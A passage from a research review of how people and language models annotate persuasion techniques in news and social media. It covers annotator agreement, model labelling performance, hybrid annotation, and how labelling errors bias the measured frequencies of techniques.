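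Agreement also varies with the type of text. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), annotators of French articles agreed more about the regular press than about alternative outlets on every label. The study rescaled raw agreement so that an even split among six annotators scored 0 and a unanimous decision scored 1. On the regular press articles, annotators rarely used most of the labels and never used two of them. Much of their agreement on these articles was therefore that a label did not apply, which counts in full because the score is not corrected for chance.

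### Which techniques annotators dispute

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also calculated a disagreement rate for each technique. They took cases in which two annotators had marked almost the same stretch of text, with lengths within 10% of each other. A technique's disagreement rate is the share of cases involving it in which the two annotators chose different labels.

| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
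|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Name-calling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| Conversation killer | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Appeal to values | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| Slogan | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Straw man | 0.200 | 0.429 | 1.00 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.429 |
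| Appeal to authority | 0.222 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Appeal to popularity | 0.231 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Guilt by association | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.333 |
| Consequential oversimplification | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.078 |
| Questioning the reputation | 0.266 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| Flag-waving | 0.286 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Appeal to time | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.368 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| False dilemma | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
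| Obfuscation or vagueness | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| Casting doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Red herring | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| Whataboutism | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

The halves are based on each annotator's average kappa with the others. The first column also includes pairs with one annotator from each half, so its figure can fall outside the range of the other two.

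Annotators seem able to learn to recognize some difficult techniques. The stronger annotators disagreed about the false dilemma in only 15% of cases, which suggests that better training would help the other annotators. Even the stronger annotators disagreed about red herrings in 60% of cases. Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute the disagreement about repetition to its definition, which covers two very different kinds of repetition.

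The order of the rare techniques is uncertain. Nine of them have a rate of 1.00 in the weaker half, probably because each has only a handful of cases. Stefanovitch and Piskorski also flag a technique as possibly unclear when the stronger half disagrees more than either of the other groups. That test flags 13 of the 23 techniques, including loaded language, where the difference is only 0.006, so it is too sensitive to show which definitions are unclear.

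Loaded language has one of the lowest disagreement rates in the table, but in absolute numbers, annotators confused it with other labels most often. Loaded language and name-calling together make up nearly half of all labels, so even a low rate produces many disputes. At the table's rates, 1,000 comparable cases of loaded language would produce 42 disputes, and 20 cases of red herrings would produce 10.

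Loaded language was most often confused with name-calling, which has a very similar definition. In one comparison across languages, annotators labelled the word for "fascist" or "fascists" as loaded language in Italian, name-calling in Polish and repetition in Russian.

The table also leaves out every passage that only one annotator marked. A rate of 0.042 therefore means that when annotators marked the same emotive phrase, they usually called it loaded language. The rate does not measure how often they marked the same phrases.

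This probably explains why the straw man looks fairly easy in the table, at 0.200, while annotators of the 2026 Slavic corpus found it among the hardest techniques. Piskorski and colleagues, who describe that corpus, point out that a reader must remember an opponent's earlier argument to notice a slight distortion of it. Whataboutism and red herrings are hard to identify in parliamentary debates because a change of topic can seem relevant. Vagueness is hard to identify because the annotator has to notice that something is missing.

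A label's difficulty also depends on which other labels are available. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a corpus of Italian social media posts labelled with 20 types of fallacy and persuasive wording. On its gamma-based agreement score, where higher is better, doubt reached 0.71, loaded language 0.44 and vagueness 0.37. Doubt was thus one of the easiest labels to agree on in FAINA, although it was one of the hardest in the European campaign.

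The two studies used different measures and different labels, which may both account for some of the reversal. FAINA has no separate label for questioning the reputation, which the European annotators often confused with casting doubt. It does have "appeal to emotion", which annotators could easily choose instead of loaded language.

### Why the annotators disagreed

Drawing on regular meetings with annotators and curators, Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most disagreement to annotators departing from the written definitions. Some took "simplification" in its everyday sense. Others used their own opinions to decide what counted as a value or an authority. Several overlooked negation. Under the guide, "nobody supports this plan" is an appeal to popularity, just as "everybody supports it" is.

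Professional habits also caused problems. Media analysts used outside knowledge, which the guide forbids, mainly when labelling simplification and distraction, and some let the truth of a claim affect the label. An annotator who considers truth may leave a frightening but accurate warning unmarked, while one who follows the guide labels it as an appeal to fear.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski accept, however, that some differences over loaded language and name-calling were cultural. A word that sounds like an insult to speakers of one language may sound just blunt to speakers of another.

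This account is plausible, but it rests on impressions from the meetings, without a count of how many disagreements each cause produced. Some disagreements attributed to annotators may also come from problems in the definitions, such as that of causal oversimplification. For example, an annotator can hardly call the invented sentence "The town lost its young people because the cinema closed" an oversimplification without some outside knowledge of why young people leave towns. Under the guide, annotators must make this judgement but may not use outside knowledge, so careful annotators could resolve the conflict in different ways.

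### What curation changes

In the European project, the annotators of each document met a curator to merge their labels and settle conflicts. Curators then checked consistency across the documents in each language, using spreadsheets that listed the labelled passages alphabetically. This made it easier to spot identical or nearly identical wording with different labels.

To measure the effect of the second step, Stefanovitch and Piskorski used a program to find passages with similar meanings, even in different languages, and calculated how often those passages had the same label. Agreement between curators rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and agreement among each curator's own decisions rose from 60.6% to 64.1%. The gains may be small partly because the curators ran out of time and, except in German and Polish, skipped attacks on reputation and manipulative wording in this step, the two groups that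 contain the most common techniques.

After both steps, the dataset's overall consistency was 57.4%. Excluding the two most common labels, loaded language and name-calling, lowered it to 34.6%, so these labels account for much of the apparent consistency. Both percentages probably understate the true consistency, because the program often matched passages that were not really alike. When the researchers checked 502 of the conflicts it flagged, 237 involved unrelated texts. The measure is more useful for comparing the dataset before and after a change than for judging its absolute quality.

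### Agreement is not correctness

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) used a campaign that labelled 22 persuasion techniques in memes to test whether agreement between annotators is a good guide to correctness. Two annotators labelled each meme independently, then agreed on consolidated labels with a third person. Every week an expert in argumentation and persuasion relabelled about 100 of these memes, 1,661 in all, and discussed the errors with the team.

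| Comparison | Cohen's kappa, range over the campaign |
|---|---|
| Individual annotators with the expert | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Individual annotators with the consolidated version | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Consolidated version with the expert | 0.46 to 0.61 |

Discussion clearly brought the labels closer to the expert's. But Bassi and colleagues found only low correlations between how much annotators agreed with one another in a given week and how much they agreed with the expert, and none were statistically significant. They conclude that agreement alone is an inadequate check on correctness.

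The conclusion is sound in principle, but this test of it is weak. The main team worked for about 13 weeks, and with 13 data points a correlation must exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Labels were also judged correct or incorrect against one expert's decisions. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that experts make mistakes and that the team only informally reviewed some of this expert's labels.

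In 1,102 cases the consolidated labels omitted a technique that the expert found, and in 706 they included one that the expert rejected. The two labeled the same words but chose different techniques in only 193 cases. As in the 2019 news corpus, there was far more disagreement about whether a technique was present than about which technique it was, and here the disagreement persisted after discussion.

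Feedback helped more with wrongly added labels than with missed ones. Wrongly added labels, such as thought-terminating cliché, came in bursts and fell soon after the expert explained the mistake. Annotators kept missing labels throughout the campaign, especially loaded language, name-calling and smears. Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators added wrong labels because they misunderstood definitions, and missed labels partly because of overload and lapses of attention. The researchers had no comparison group working without feedback, so they could not separate the expert's influence from the effect of practice.

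### Error or a legitimate difference in reading

These findings support the view that low agreement comes mostly from annotator error. Annotators forgot rules, overlooked passages and brought in habits from other work. Stronger annotators agreed more than weaker ones, and discussion moved labels towards an expert's judgement. If so, more training, clearer definitions and stricter curation should raise agreement.

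Other researchers argue that a text can support several correct labels. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Are you for America? Vote for me!" A reader could take this as a false dilemma, implying that anyone who votes otherwise is against America, or simply as an appeal for votes. Annotators may also set different thresholds for what counts as frightening or insulting. Helwe and colleagues therefore allow several correct answers for a passage in their reference labels, including "no fallacy".

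Two experts also disagreed about a comment in *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of news comments that crowd workers wrote to contain particular fallacies. The comment ended by stating what democracy is about, which one expert called a fallacy and the other considered a legitimate way to define the word. Annotators sometimes found a different fallacy from the one the writer had been asked to use.

FAINA provides the best evidence that some disagreement remains after careful work. Two experts labelled 1,440 posts in five rounds and discussed every difference after each round. They corrected lapses of attention but kept the differences they considered genuine. After about 380 person-hours, agreement (gamma) was 0.62 for spans alone and 0.54 when labels were included. The scores after discussion hardly rose from round to round, and by the last round the experts were less willing to concede. Ramponi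 and colleagues think this was because they understood the techniques better by then. It could also mean that each had settled into a habit, since the two experts themselves decided which differences were genuine.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates annotation errors from real disagreement more systematically. Its annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. At least a month later, they reviewed their own explanations and each other's. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it no longer accepted their reasons for it, so a minority label could still be valid if its annotator stood by the explanation.

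Other researchers look for patterns in each annotator's decisions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found stable differences in how strictly annotators judged labels in a similar task, and treats these as a sign of real differences in interpretation. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated premises, proposes that an annotator's uncharacteristic votes are the most likely to be errors.

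Neither approach would settle whether an annotator has made an error in labelling persuasion techniques. A media analyst who fact-checks every article is consistent and would probably defend the resulting labels a month later, but still breaks the guide's rules. A better test is whether the guide specifies the correct label. It counts "nobody supports this plan" as an appeal to popularity, so an annotator who rejects that label has made an error. But it sets no exact threshold for how emotive a word must be to count as loaded language, so two careful annotators can differ there without either being wrong.

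Such differences can affect totals as well as individual spans. The two FAINA experts' overall span counts were within 10% of each other, but one expert marked loaded language, the most common label, at least a fifth more often than the other.

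## How well language models label persuasion techniques

Language models are moderately good at identifying which kinds of persuasion technique an article contains, but much worse at marking the words that carry each one. The invented sentence "The water company's pampered bosses have poisoned our rivers" can be labelled at three levels of difficulty. The easiest task is to decide whether it contains any technique. A harder one is to name the technique groups, here attack on reputation and manipulative wording. The hardest is to mark exactly the words "pampered bosses" as name-calling and "poisoned" as loaded language.

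Researchers use either prompting or fine-tuning to get language models to label persuasion techniques. In prompting, they give a general-purpose model written instructions and definitions, sometimes with a few examples. In fine-tuning, they train a model further on texts that people have already labelled. A fine-tuned model learns the annotators' habits as well as their definitions, which gives it an advantage when researchers score it against labels from the same project.

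### Deciding whether a text contains any technique

Kmainasi and colleagues prompted models from several developers, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (a 2026 model), to judge whether texts in their Arabic and English corpus used any persuasion technique. The correct answer was "yes" if annotators had marked at least one of 23 techniques. The macro-F1 scores average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" texts.

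| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the more common answer | 0.380 | 0.419 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.763 | 0.735 |

Newer and larger models had no clear advantage here. In Arabic, Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better than a coin flip. In each language, the best prompted model had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a fine-tuned model of that size did best overall.

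Llama and Qwen ranked in opposite orders in Arabic and English. About 64% of the Arabic texts contain a technique, compared with only 28% of the English ones, so a model that readily answers "yes" would have an advantage in Arabic that it would lose in English. If this explains the reversal, the models differ more in how much persuasion a text must contain before they answer "yes" than in what they recognise. Whatever the cause, a model's good score in one language is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

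Adding similar, already labelled texts to the prompt improved Qwen's results on all the Arabic tasks but lowered the yes-or-no score in English.

### Naming the technique groups in an article

Modzelewski and colleagues compared several prompts for finding the six technique groups in 536 human-labeled English news articles. They ran each prompt on five models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

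| Prompt | Average micro-F1 | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with definitions of all groups and techniques | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| A separate prompt for each group, with the same definitions | 0.689 | 0.042 |
| One prompt with the names of the groups only | 0.664 | 0.030 |

Definitions helped, as they did when Sawiński and colleagues let a model rewrite them. One long prompt also worked better than six shorter ones, which is more surprising because a model might be expected to do better with one question at a time.

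Most of that advantage came from the distraction group, where the long prompt scored 0.71 and the separate prompt 0.48. In each of the other five groups, the scores differed by about 0.04 or less. When the prompt defined only distraction, the model may have applied that label to doubtful passages because it could not see that another group's definition fit better. The experiment did not test this explanation.

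Longer definitions improved the scores for only some groups of techniques. When the researchers added the individual techniques to a prompt that already defined the groups, the score for attack on reputation rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but the score for distraction fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

With the best prompt, scores ranged from 0.63 for simplification and calls to 0.84 for manipulative wording. The high score may not mean that models recognise manipulative wording well, because a long article gives a writer many chances to use an emotive word. A rule that answered "yes" for every article could therefore also score highly. The published tables compare the prompts with one another but not with such a rule.

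The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. An F1 of 0.72 for labeling groups of techniques in whole articles isn't directly comparable to GPT-5's 0.657 for a yes-or-no label, because the second test used much shorter texts and averaged F1 differently. When Kmainasi and colleagues gave the same model several tasks on the same texts, its scores generally fell as the labels became more detailed.

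### Marking the exact words

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) report the best-documented test of span labelling in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. They gave six models 100 articles from the 2019 English news corpus, with definitions of its 18 techniques, and compared the models' spans with the corpus's final human labels. They measured agreement using F1 scores, with partial credit for overlapping spans.

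| Model | Labels per article | F1, spans only | F1, spans with labels | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.5 | 0.343 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0 | 0.255 | 0.103 | 0.155 |
| o3-mini | 3.7 | 0.249 | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 0.230 | 0.066 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.5 | 0.209 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 0.166 | 0.054 | 0.066 |

Human annotators applied an average of 14.2 labels per article, and five of the six models applied far fewer. All six marked longer spans of text than the annotators did. GPT-4o's spans averaged 91 characters, compared with 40 for the human spans.

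Every model's F1 fell by more than half when scoring required the correct label as well as the correct location. Agreement between the human annotators of the same corpus, measured by gamma, hardly fell when their labels also had to match. F1 and gamma are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that these models had trouble identifying the technique even when they found the passage.

Kasner and colleagues compare the models with a human gamma of 0.31 and report 0.16 as the best model's score, although their detailed results show 0.202 for Gemini. The human figure comes from the pilot, and gamma in the main annotation was only 0.24 and 0.28. Gemini was therefore closer to the human level than the paper's discussion suggests, though still below it.

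*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on six of the same techniques. It used several styles of prompt and compared the models with two classifiers trained on labelled propaganda.

| System | Macro-F1 over six techniques |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, best prompt | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.14 |
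| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.16 |
| Classifier by the creators of the corpus | 0.14 |
| Classifier from the 2020 SemEval competition | 0.67 |

The last score probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning. The 2020 competition had separate tasks for finding spans and for naming the technique used in a given span. Scores for individual techniques must come from the second task, in which systems were given the spans, whereas GPT-4 had to find them as well.

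Kmainasi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both models on the same Arabic texts. Their fine-tuned model scored 0.421 for labelled spans, and GPT-4 scored 0.117. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the fine-tuned model still scored far below 0.67, and in English it scored only 0.255.

The prompted models in these span tests date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Newer models may not do much better, though, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still trailed a small fine-tuned model on the much easier yes-or-no task.

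### Agreement between models

Many projects have no human labels to test a model against, so researchers run several models on the same texts and compare the results. Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dharma, Data and Deception* with 100 YouTube videos about drinking cow urine as medicine, a practice that some Indian religious and political groups support. About 81% of the videos promoted it and the rest debunked it.

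Six models inserted tags for 14 persuasive cues into English transcripts of the videos. The cues included appeals to authority, appeals to tradition or religion, scientific jargon and "efficacy appeals", which are promises that an action will prevent or cure something. Four people then accepted or rejected the tags.

| Model | Tags per transcript | Tags people accepted | Most common cue |
|---|---|---|---|
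| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 90.1% | Tradition or religion |
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 89.5% | Tradition or religion |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 91.7% | Authority |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8.9 | 94.0% | Efficacy |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 93.0% | Efficacy |
| GPT-5 | 19.9 | 91.1% | Efficacy |

GPT-5 inserted six times as many tags as GPT-4o, and four people accepted about nine in ten from each model. If their judgements were right and hold for all the tags, GPT-5 found about 18 genuine cues per transcript and GPT-4o found three, so GPT-4o missed at least five in six. The acceptance rate does not measure missed cues, because the four people judged only the tags a model had proposed and did not search for others.

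The study's headline figure of 90.1% is the raw agreement among the people who checked the tags. Corrected for chance, this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33, because two people who each accept 92% of the tags at random would still agree on about 85% of them. It is also unclear how many tags they checked. The text of the paper gives 2,471, its tables add up to about 2,945, and the averages per transcript imply about 5,800 tags in total.

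Efficacy appeals were about three times as dense in promoting videos as in debunking ones, while rebuttals were nearly five times as dense in the debunking videos. Munir and colleagues describe scientific jargon as typical of debunkers, but their table shows more than twice as much of it in the promoting videos. Statistical significance also depended on which model labelled the videos. The cues associated with promoters were significantly more common in promoting videos with labels from four of the six models, and the cues associated with debunkers were significantly more common in debunking videos with labels from three.

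Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, compared Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4 on a more detailed list. The models labelled 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. For each of the persuaders' 10,600 turns, each model chose one label from 41 persuasion strategies and nine types of ordinary conversation, such as greetings.

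All three models chose the same label on 34.1% of turns and the same broad category on 47.5%. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for the detailed labels and from 0.66 to 0.75 for distinguishing persuasion from ordinary conversation.

If each turn has exactly one correct label, at least one of the three models must be wrong on the 65.9% of turns where their labels don't all match. Their average error rate is therefore at least a third of 65.9%, or about 22%, so their average accuracy can't be higher than about 78%.

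High agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their labels are accurate, because models, like annotators, can make the same mistake. All three models might label "killed" as loaded language in "The earthquake killed 40 people", although the word is a plain description. Shared mistakes are likely because models learn from overlapping text and, in these studies, also received the same definitions.

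The donation study offers slight evidence that models share labelling habits that people do not. On a rough three-way division of turns, Qwen's labels agreed with earlier human labels at a kappa of 0.51, lower than the models' agreement with one another on the two-way division. The comparison is loose because the categories differ.

An expert also reviewed 100 of the model labels and confirmed 84. This review is more informative than agreement between models, but the expert could see each label before judging it, and for many of the disputed labels, a similar label would also have been defensible.

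Models can disagree about individual labels and still lead a study to the same conclusion. Qwen labeled 104 conversations as containing attempts to induce guilt, Mistral 35 and Phi-4 36, and only 16 conversations got the label from all three. With each model's labels, the donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower in the conversations labeled this way. This agreement supports the finding but doesn't prove it, because the models were given up to five earlier turns along with each new one, and all three may have been more likely to label a message as inducing guilt when the listener was already resisting.

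### Hybrid annotation

In hybrid annotation, a model proposes labels and people check them or use them to make their own decision. The main attraction is speed. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) measured speed and agreement on English tweets containing Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine.

In the first round, three annotators read 355 tweets and chose the most important of 14 techniques in each, without help. In the second round, they again chose one technique per tweet, but they also saw the suspicious spans that the model Llama 3.3 70B had extracted and labelled. The researchers hid the technique that the model had chosen for the whole tweet.

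| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators chose the same technique | 7.6% | 47.9% |
| At least two chose the same technique | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, 14 techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, three broad categories | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

The suggestions may not account for all of these large gains. The researchers drew the first sample at random but chose the second to cover the model's labels more evenly, which may have brought in clearer examples. They also replaced the most experienced annotator with a new one, while the other two had practised in the first round. Sahitaj and colleagues accept that familiarity with the task may explain part of the gain in speed.

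A more serious problem is that people may simply follow the model. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the model's hidden choice at a kappa of 0.84. This could mean the model was accurate, or that its visible suggestions steered the annotators towards its answer.

Hiding the model's overall choice did little to prevent copying, because annotators could often infer it from the visible labels. In tweets with at least three spans, the first span's label matched the overall choice 77% of the time, so an annotator could match the hidden choice that often by copying the first label without reading the tweet. Two annotators who both did this would agree every time, in 15 seconds or less, and produce a perfect alpha.

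There is no evidence that the annotators behaved like this, but the study's measures could not have detected it. Sahitaj and colleagues mention the risk but do not test for it. A study could do so by planting some wrong suggestions and counting how often annotators accept them, or by comparing the results with labels from experts who had seen no suggestions.

Suggestions also draw annotators' attention to what the model has found, so someone who checks only the suggested spans would miss any propaganda the model overlooked. The model marked no spans in 94 of the 4,534 tweets that earlier annotators had classed as propaganda. The researchers read those 94 and judged that 30 contained fairly clear propaganda.

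Researchers can avoid this influence by having people label a sample before seeing any model output. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, when they needed a model to find 40 techniques in chatbot replies and Reddit comments. They had two experts label 53 replies and 65 comments, then compared the experts' labels with those from GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's labels were closest to the experts' on both kinds of text.

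Such samples need to be fairly large. Poungpeth and colleagues tried each model with two prompts and three randomness settings, for a total of 18 combinations. They compared these on only 53 replies, so the best-scoring combination probably led partly by luck and would do slightly worse on new texts.

### When a model disagrees with an unreliable label

The scores for spans and groups measure agreement with human labels, but annotators often miss techniques or mark them wrongly, so even a perfect model would lose points. Suppose an article contains 20 instances of persuasion techniques, and the annotators label 12 of them correctly but also add three incorrect labels. A model that labels exactly the 20 real instances would have a precision of 0.60 (12/20), a recall of 0.80 (12/15) and an F1 of 0.69.

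Because their models' precision was so low, Jose and Greenstadt raise the possibility that annotators overlooked real instances of the techniques. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 found 53% of the passages that annotators had labelled as exaggeration or minimisation, but only 4% of the passages it marked matched a human label. Some of the other 96% may be real instances, but probably not most of them, since the annotators would have had to miss the technique far more often than they found it.

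Kasner and colleagues manually judged 108 propaganda labels from their six models without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Verdict | Labels |
|---|---|
| Correct | 55 |
| Partly correct | 6 |
| Real technique, wrong label | 14 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 2 |

About half the labels were correct by this check, but the models' precision against the human labels was only 7% to 15%. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore probably defensible labels that were missing from the human annotations.

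The size of the gap is uncertain, however. The sample contained one label per technique from each model, so a rare technique such as the straw man counted as much as a common one such as loaded language. Only one researcher judged each label, usually after seeing the model's reason for it, and a fluent reason can make a weak label seem acceptable. The researchers also did not check the human propaganda labels in the same way. They checked human labels only for a different task, finding errors in automatically written reports, where they judged 49 of 108 human labels and 52 of 108 model labels correct.

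As with disagreements between annotators, a model's label that differs from a human's is clearly wrong only if the annotation guide supports the human's label. Where the guide leaves room for judgement, the model's label is better treated as a label from one more annotator.

Fine-tuned models may also have an advantage because they learn the annotators' habits. If annotators in one project regularly overlook mild insults, a model trained on their labels will learn to leave them unmarked and will score well for it, while a prompted model that marks them will lose points. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the fine-tuned Qwen may come from such habits, although it is impossible to tell from the scores how much.

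A fairer test would mix human and model labels, hide their origin and ask several trained experts to judge them against the guide. The experts would also need to search some texts from scratch to find techniques that both the annotators and the model had missed. Even a model that did as well as a typical annotator on this test could skew the results, because it would tend to repeat the same errors across the whole corpus, while the different habits of forty annotators partly offset one another.

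## How labelling errors change the frequencies

Annotators and models both miss persuasion techniques and mark them where there are none. Labelling more articles does not remove these mistakes, because a bigger corpus contains more of them. Their effect on a comparison between disinformation and reliable news depends mainly on whether they are equally common in both.

### The error formula

Suppose researchers want to know what share of articles contain an appeal to fear. The detection rate, another name for recall, is the share of articles with the appeal that receive the label. The false-alarm rate is the share of articles without it that receive the label anyway. Together they determine what the researchers will observe:

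observed prevalence = true prevalence × detection rate + (1 − true prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Epidemiologists developed this formula for imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models. Solving it for the true prevalence gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

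### Equal errors shrink a gap

In the first example, disinformation really does contain more fear appeals, and the annotators make mistakes at the same rates in both corpora.

| | True prevalence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observed prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 40% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 28% + 9% = 37% |
| Reliable news | 20% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 14% + 12% = 26% |
| Gap | 20 points | | | 11 points |

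The gap shrinks because false alarms add more to the corpus with fewer real instances. The observed gap is the true gap times the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. That difference is 0.55 here, so a true gap of 20 percentage points becomes 11. The odds ratio also falls, from 2.7 to 1.7. Disinformation still has the higher observed frequency, so a researcher who knows that the error rates are the same in both corpora can treat the observed gap as a cautious estimate.

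Labelling errors distort the frequencies of rare techniques most. If 4% of disinformation articles and 2% of news articles contained a straw man, the same error rates would produce observed figures of 17.2% and 16.1%. The twofold difference would almost disappear, and more than nine in ten of the straw man labels in the news corpus would be wrong.

### Unequal errors can create a gap

Now suppose that 30% of the articles in each corpus contain a fear appeal and that annotators detect 70% of them in both, but that the false-alarm rate is 10% in news and 30% in disinformation.

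| Per 1,000 articles | Reliable news | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a fear appeal | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled | 210 | 210 |
| Articles without one | 700 | 700 |
| Wrongly labelled | 70 | 210 |
| Observed prevalence | 28% | 42% |

Labelling error alone has produced a 14-point gap. Correcting both figures with the average false-alarm rate of 0.20 would double that gap, giving 16% for news and 44% for disinformation. The correction works only when it uses each corpus's own error rates.

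A good overall score can hide this problem. In a different setting, Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to detect invented answers. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. In the scorer's labels, the rate of invented answers was 9.3 percentage points higher for one prompt that expressed certainty than for a neutral prompt. When another language model relabelled the same answers using a written rubric, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was compatible with zero.

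The false-alarm rates come from only 48 answers per prompt, so the variation among them could be due to chance, and no human checked the reference labels. The overstatement of 7 points is better supported, because it comes from 300 matched pairs of answers and its 95% interval, 1.3 to 12.8 points, excludes zero.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models relabel texts from 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 possible differences between groups of texts, using first the human labels and then the models' labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. These rates give equal weight to two kinds of error: finding a difference that the human labels did not support, and missing or reversing one that they did.

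Some of those wrong conclusions came from results that just crossed the threshold for statistical significance. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and a study of persuasion techniques would have to keep many such texts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may label more accurately, but accuracy only partly prevented wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

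### How the errors become unequal

Annotators who recognise an outlet or its politics may let that influence how they label its text. In a 2018 experiment, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer asked ten people to classify statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers randomly varied the party named in each statement. Annotators judged statements that named the Greens more positively and those that named the far-right Freedom Party more negatively.

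Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models and found the same pattern. Adding the Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17 percentage points more likely. The names of centrist parties also changed the models' labels, although they had not affected the human annotators. Judging sentiment is a different task from labelling techniques, but identifying loaded language and name-calling requires much the same judgement about tone.

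In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models assessed 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the source was hidden, but much less when the prompt attributed the statement to another model or to a person of a given nationality. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that source labels also affect more recent models. Claude gave texts higher scores when a label credited them to a rival company's model, while Gemini gave such texts lower scores, although these estimates came from only four texts.

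An annotator who suspects that a claim is false may also be quicker to see a persuasion technique in it, as the fact-checkers in the European project sometimes were. False claims are concentrated in the disinformation corpus, so this bias raises the false-alarm rate there.

Quotations can instead inflate the count of a technique. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained a detector for six techniques and examined its mistakes. It could flag name-calling in a sentence that only reported an insult, such as one about football fans who had called a goalkeeper "useless". It also had trouble telling an appeal to fear from a factual report about earthquake risk.

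Such a detector probably has more chances to make this mistake in reliable news. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of French-language influence campaigns, found that propagandist articles quote outside voices markedly less often than the mainstream press does. False alarms from quotations would therefore raise the figure for news and could hide a real gap. Whether these labels are false alarms depends on the research question. The European guidelines count techniques that appear in quotations, which suits a study of what readers encounter but not a study of how journalists write.

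Fact-checks pose a similar problem because they repeat the claims they refute. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on replies that rebutted false or hateful posts. GPT-4 misread 23% of the replies to misinformation as making the false claim. Instructions that explained the difference between making a claim and mentioning it reduced these errors, and current models may make fewer of them.

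### Longer texts

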